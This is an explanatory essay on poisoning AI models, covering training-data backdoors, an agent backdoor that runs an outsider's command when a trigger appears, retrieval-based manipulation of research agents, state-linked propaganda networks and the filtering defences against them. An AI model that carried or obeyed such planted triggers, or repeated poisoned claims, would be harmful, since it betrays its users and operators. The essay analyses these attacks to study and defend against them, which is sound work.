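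A page can influence a model's answers through retrieval within hours, because it only has to enter a search engine's index and rank well for the question. The influence ends once someone removes the page and the index updates. Influence through training usually takes months, because the operator has to collect the page, keep it through filtering, train the model and release it. Deleting the page after that doesn't change the finished model. Readers can check the source if an answer based on retrieval links to the page, but there is no reliable record of where a model learned something in training.

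Writing text only for models to retrieve is closer to strategic classification than to strategic data manipulation, because it changes the input to a model that is already trained. However, the same page may end up in a later model's training data.

Most reported successes involve retrieval because its effects are quick and easy to observe. Anyone can publish a claim, ask a chatbot about it soon afterwards and take a screenshot. Showing that a page influenced a model through training would require comparing the model with another trained without that page, which takes a lot of computing power and access to the training data.

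### A near-constant number of documents

The best evidence about training therefore comes from researchers who train models themselves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used more text for the larger models, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set that trained the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

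The phrase worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet it needed no more planted documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. In fine-tuning, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

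This fits the theory of planted signals, in which a group only has to outnumber the outsiders who use the same mark. If nobody else uses a phrase, adding ordinary text to the collection creates no competing documents, so the group needs the same number as before. But if one document in a million contains the phrase, a collection of 100 million documents has 100 competing ones and a collection of a billion has 1,000. To guarantee 90 per cent success in the worst case, the group would then need about 1,000 documents in the smaller collection and 10,000 in the larger. So there is no reason to expect a constant number for claims about subjects that many people write about.

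The result also suggests that a group on a platform with 40 times as many CVs as in the experiment with freelancers would need only slightly more members, if any, to plant a mark. That experiment left the question open.

As in the CV experiment, the models needed far more examples than an ideal learner would. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on planted examples before it learns the behaviour. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

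Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is a narrow behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the planted behaviour.

### What later training removes

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much of the effect of planted text survives later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text made up as much as 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. At that level, the largest model favoured the promoted company in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, up from 52.5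 per cent without the planted text. Ordinary training in following instructions reduced this difference from 19 percentage points to 2.6 in the largest model, and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Planted text taught the models to run an outsider's command when a certain mark was present. All later training used clean data, and the larger models kept more of what the planted text had taught them.

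| Prompts on which the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark that occurs naturally on the target's computer | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that an outsider has to insert | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without the mark, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unaltered models on ordinary tasks.

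The two studies probably got different results because they planted different things. Training a model to follow instructions changes how it answers questions in general, so it may remove a general preference for one company. It may not change how the model responds to a mark that never appears in that training. However, the model sizes in the two studies barely overlap, so this is only a plausible explanation.

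The agent study does not directly test whether the number of documents needed stays constant, because all its models trained on 100 billion tokens. In the tests shown in the table, planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the total, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed. But the largest model still ran the command occasionally when the planted share was 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. That the naturally occurring mark worked better does not contradict the theory either, since text that is common on one company's computers may still be rare on the web.

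Both studies put the planted text straight into the training data, whereas a member of the public has to get it past the operator's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely a comment on a web page is to get through. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of comments survived the step that extracts a page's text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then survived filtering. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 0.13 per cent for a randomly chosen page. At that rate, someone would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data.

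The researchers point out that 0.13 per cent of a web collection is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of one open dataset. But reaching that level would require posting a comment on every page that accepts comments. They posted nothing on live sites and tested one set of filters, so commercial operators' filters may let through more or fewer comments.

### Making a model worse at everything

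Some people want to ruin models altogether. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that hopes to make future models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the Reddit community r/poison began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. (A Reddit spokesperson quoted in the same article calls it r/poisonai.)

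Damaging a whole model takes far more text than planting one signal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with various shares of corrupted text. They measured the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. With a corrupted share $\epsilon$, the relative rise was roughly

$$\Delta(\epsilon)\approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

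where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The damage depends on the share of corrupted text, so a fixed number of bad documents does less harm as the training data grow. Halder and colleagues prove that in a well-behaved model $a$ would normally be 2, which means that a tenth of the corrupted text would do a hundredth of the damage. Their real models had exponents that were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare but informative examples in the data.

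If all 46,000 followers of r/poison wrote 100 tokens of nonsense every day for a year, they would produce about 1.7 billion tokens. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the more than 10 trillion that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and filters would remove some of it. The community has a much better chance of making a model repeat one odd claim that nobody else writes about.

The best-known success of this kind probably came through retrieval. In June 2026, people who asked DuckDuckGo whether President Trump was dead got an AI-written summary falsely claiming that he had died of rabies on 7 June. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) and Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, attribute this to a deliberate campaign. PCWPlus' *A DuckDuckGo AI-ja halottnak hazudta Donald Trumpot* reports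 only, citing Futurism, that a Reddit community may have played a part.

AdNews quotes a post that gives the same date and cause of death, in a story so absurd that few human readers would believe it. The match is good circumstantial evidence that such posts were the source, but it does not show which pages DuckDuckGo's software fetched. The first reports appeared on 26 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. That is very little time to train and release a new model, though the article describes the model as having absorbed the claim. By 19 August the summary appeared to have been corrected.

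### Sellers who write for AI search

Marketers who write public text to influence language models call the practice *generative engine optimisation*, after search engine optimisation. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reports that sellers of peptides, which some people take as unapproved supplements, spammed a Reddit community for this purpose. Reddit is an obvious target because it is among the sources that chatbots cite most, according to company executives and outside studies mentioned in Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

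The spam is evidence of what sellers are attempting. The main source for measuring how well it could work is a Cornell study, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026). The researchers studied agents that run many searches and then write a report with sources. They gave three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Searches for differently worded questions on the same topic often returned the same Reddit threads and other pages that the public can add to.

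They then simulated an attack by intercepting the search results, so that no false text appeared on the live web. For each topic, they took the search engine's excerpt from one such page and added about 13 words promoting something invented.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text reached the agent | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report mentioned the invented item | 31% | 37% | 22% |
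| Same, counting only runs that the text reached | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The widely quoted range of 38 to 51 per cent comes from the last row. Over all runs, the success rate was 22 to 37 per cent. Success also varied by topic. When the text reached the agents, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in at least 45 per cent of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent.

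404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* links these results to ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but Zhang and colleagues only counted the sources that the two companies' research agents cited, without attacking either company's products. Pages open to public contributions supplied 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's agent and 0.4 per cent of those from OpenAI's. The open-source agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and newer models may be harder to fool. The simulation left out moderators, who might delete a promotional comment before a search engine indexed it.

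After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a community for medical supplements realised that sellers were already targeting it, and they changed their practices. The researchers then tested 460 questions about supplements with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent of all reports mentioned a compound that does not exist. In the earlier test, a planted page almost never reached an agent answering general questions about supplements for weight loss or muscle growth. The researchers think that health authorities and similar sources dominate the search results on weight loss.

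### State-linked publishing

Governments and their contractors have also published text to influence chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the training of a multilingual model, summarises investigations that found the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that its main aim was apparently to flood the training data of language models, a tactic that some call *LLM grooming*. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

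The number of articles was measured, but the network's aim is inferred from its behavior. The audit shows that chatbots repeated the claims, but not whether they learned them in training or found them through search. Chatbots repeated the claims in a third of the audited answers, but that rate can't be applied to their answers in general because the questions were about claims the network was already spreading.

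Other researchers attribute such errors to gaps in reliable coverage. They argue that a chatbot repeats a network's claim when asked about something so obscure that hardly anyone else has written about it, and does much better on subjects that reputable outlets cover. The supplement results are consistent with this, at least for retrieval, since planted text succeeded more often where authoritative sources were scarce.

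The two explanations are partly compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not it looks for them, and planted signals work best where there is little competing text. If the network's volume is the problem, operators should block its sites. But if the problem is the gaps, another network could fill them, so it would help more to publish reliable pages or have chatbots indicate when they found little. A useful test would compare the same chatbots' answers on well-covered and poorly covered claims, with search switched on and off.

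Most of the evidence on newer campaigns concerns what they published. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and, according to the Guardian, was part of an effort to make chatbots argue for Israel. The site published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the Israeli government had paid the advertising firm behind the site nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

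None of this shows that any chatbot changed its answers. A hundred documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment, even for a phrase that nobody else used, and an enormous amount of other text discusses Israel. Influence through retrieval is more plausible, especially for narrowly worded questions that match one of the reports. The column overgeneralises when it warns that a company keeps whatever its chatbot takes in from the web and that this becomes training data. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, filters discarded about 94 per cent of the pages with comments that reached them.

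*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines 84 websites and finds leaked instructions to a language model on 50 of them, including one to talk about Putin positively. The leaks are strong evidence that software wrote at least some of the articles. They do not show whether the publishers meant the articles for human readers or for other models.

### What operators and platforms filter

*TildeOpen LLM* reports that Russian state propaganda was removed from the model's training data, including domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic. To their knowledge, nobody had done this for a language model before. Other operators may do the same without announcing it, but outsiders can't easily check, because operators' public summaries of their training data have so far not named individual websites.

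Graf and colleagues tested an open set of common filters, which removes pages from blocked addresses, pages with odd lengths or too much repetition, pages in the wrong language and pages that score badly for quality. A fluent false comment on a good page can pass all of these filters. Some operators also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in natural language. The researchers suggest that operators treat comments separately from the rest of a page and flag text that appears between one crawl and the next.

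Filtering at the time of the search has similar limits. Zhang and colleagues found that common statistical detectors could not reliably identify the planted text, which was more fluent than what people ordinarily write on Reddit. Blocking eight large platforms, including Reddit and Wikipedia, keeps text planted there away from the agent, but it can miss other sites where the public can post. Blocking lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers doubt that the score captures what readers lose, since people often consult these platforms for first-hand advice.

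Much of the filtering therefore falls to the platforms. Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit also catches nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit has taken no action against the community that spreads absurd stories about the president, because it considers them obvious satire. That is a reasonable rule for protecting human readers, but it leaves the posts online for search tools and training crawlers to collect.
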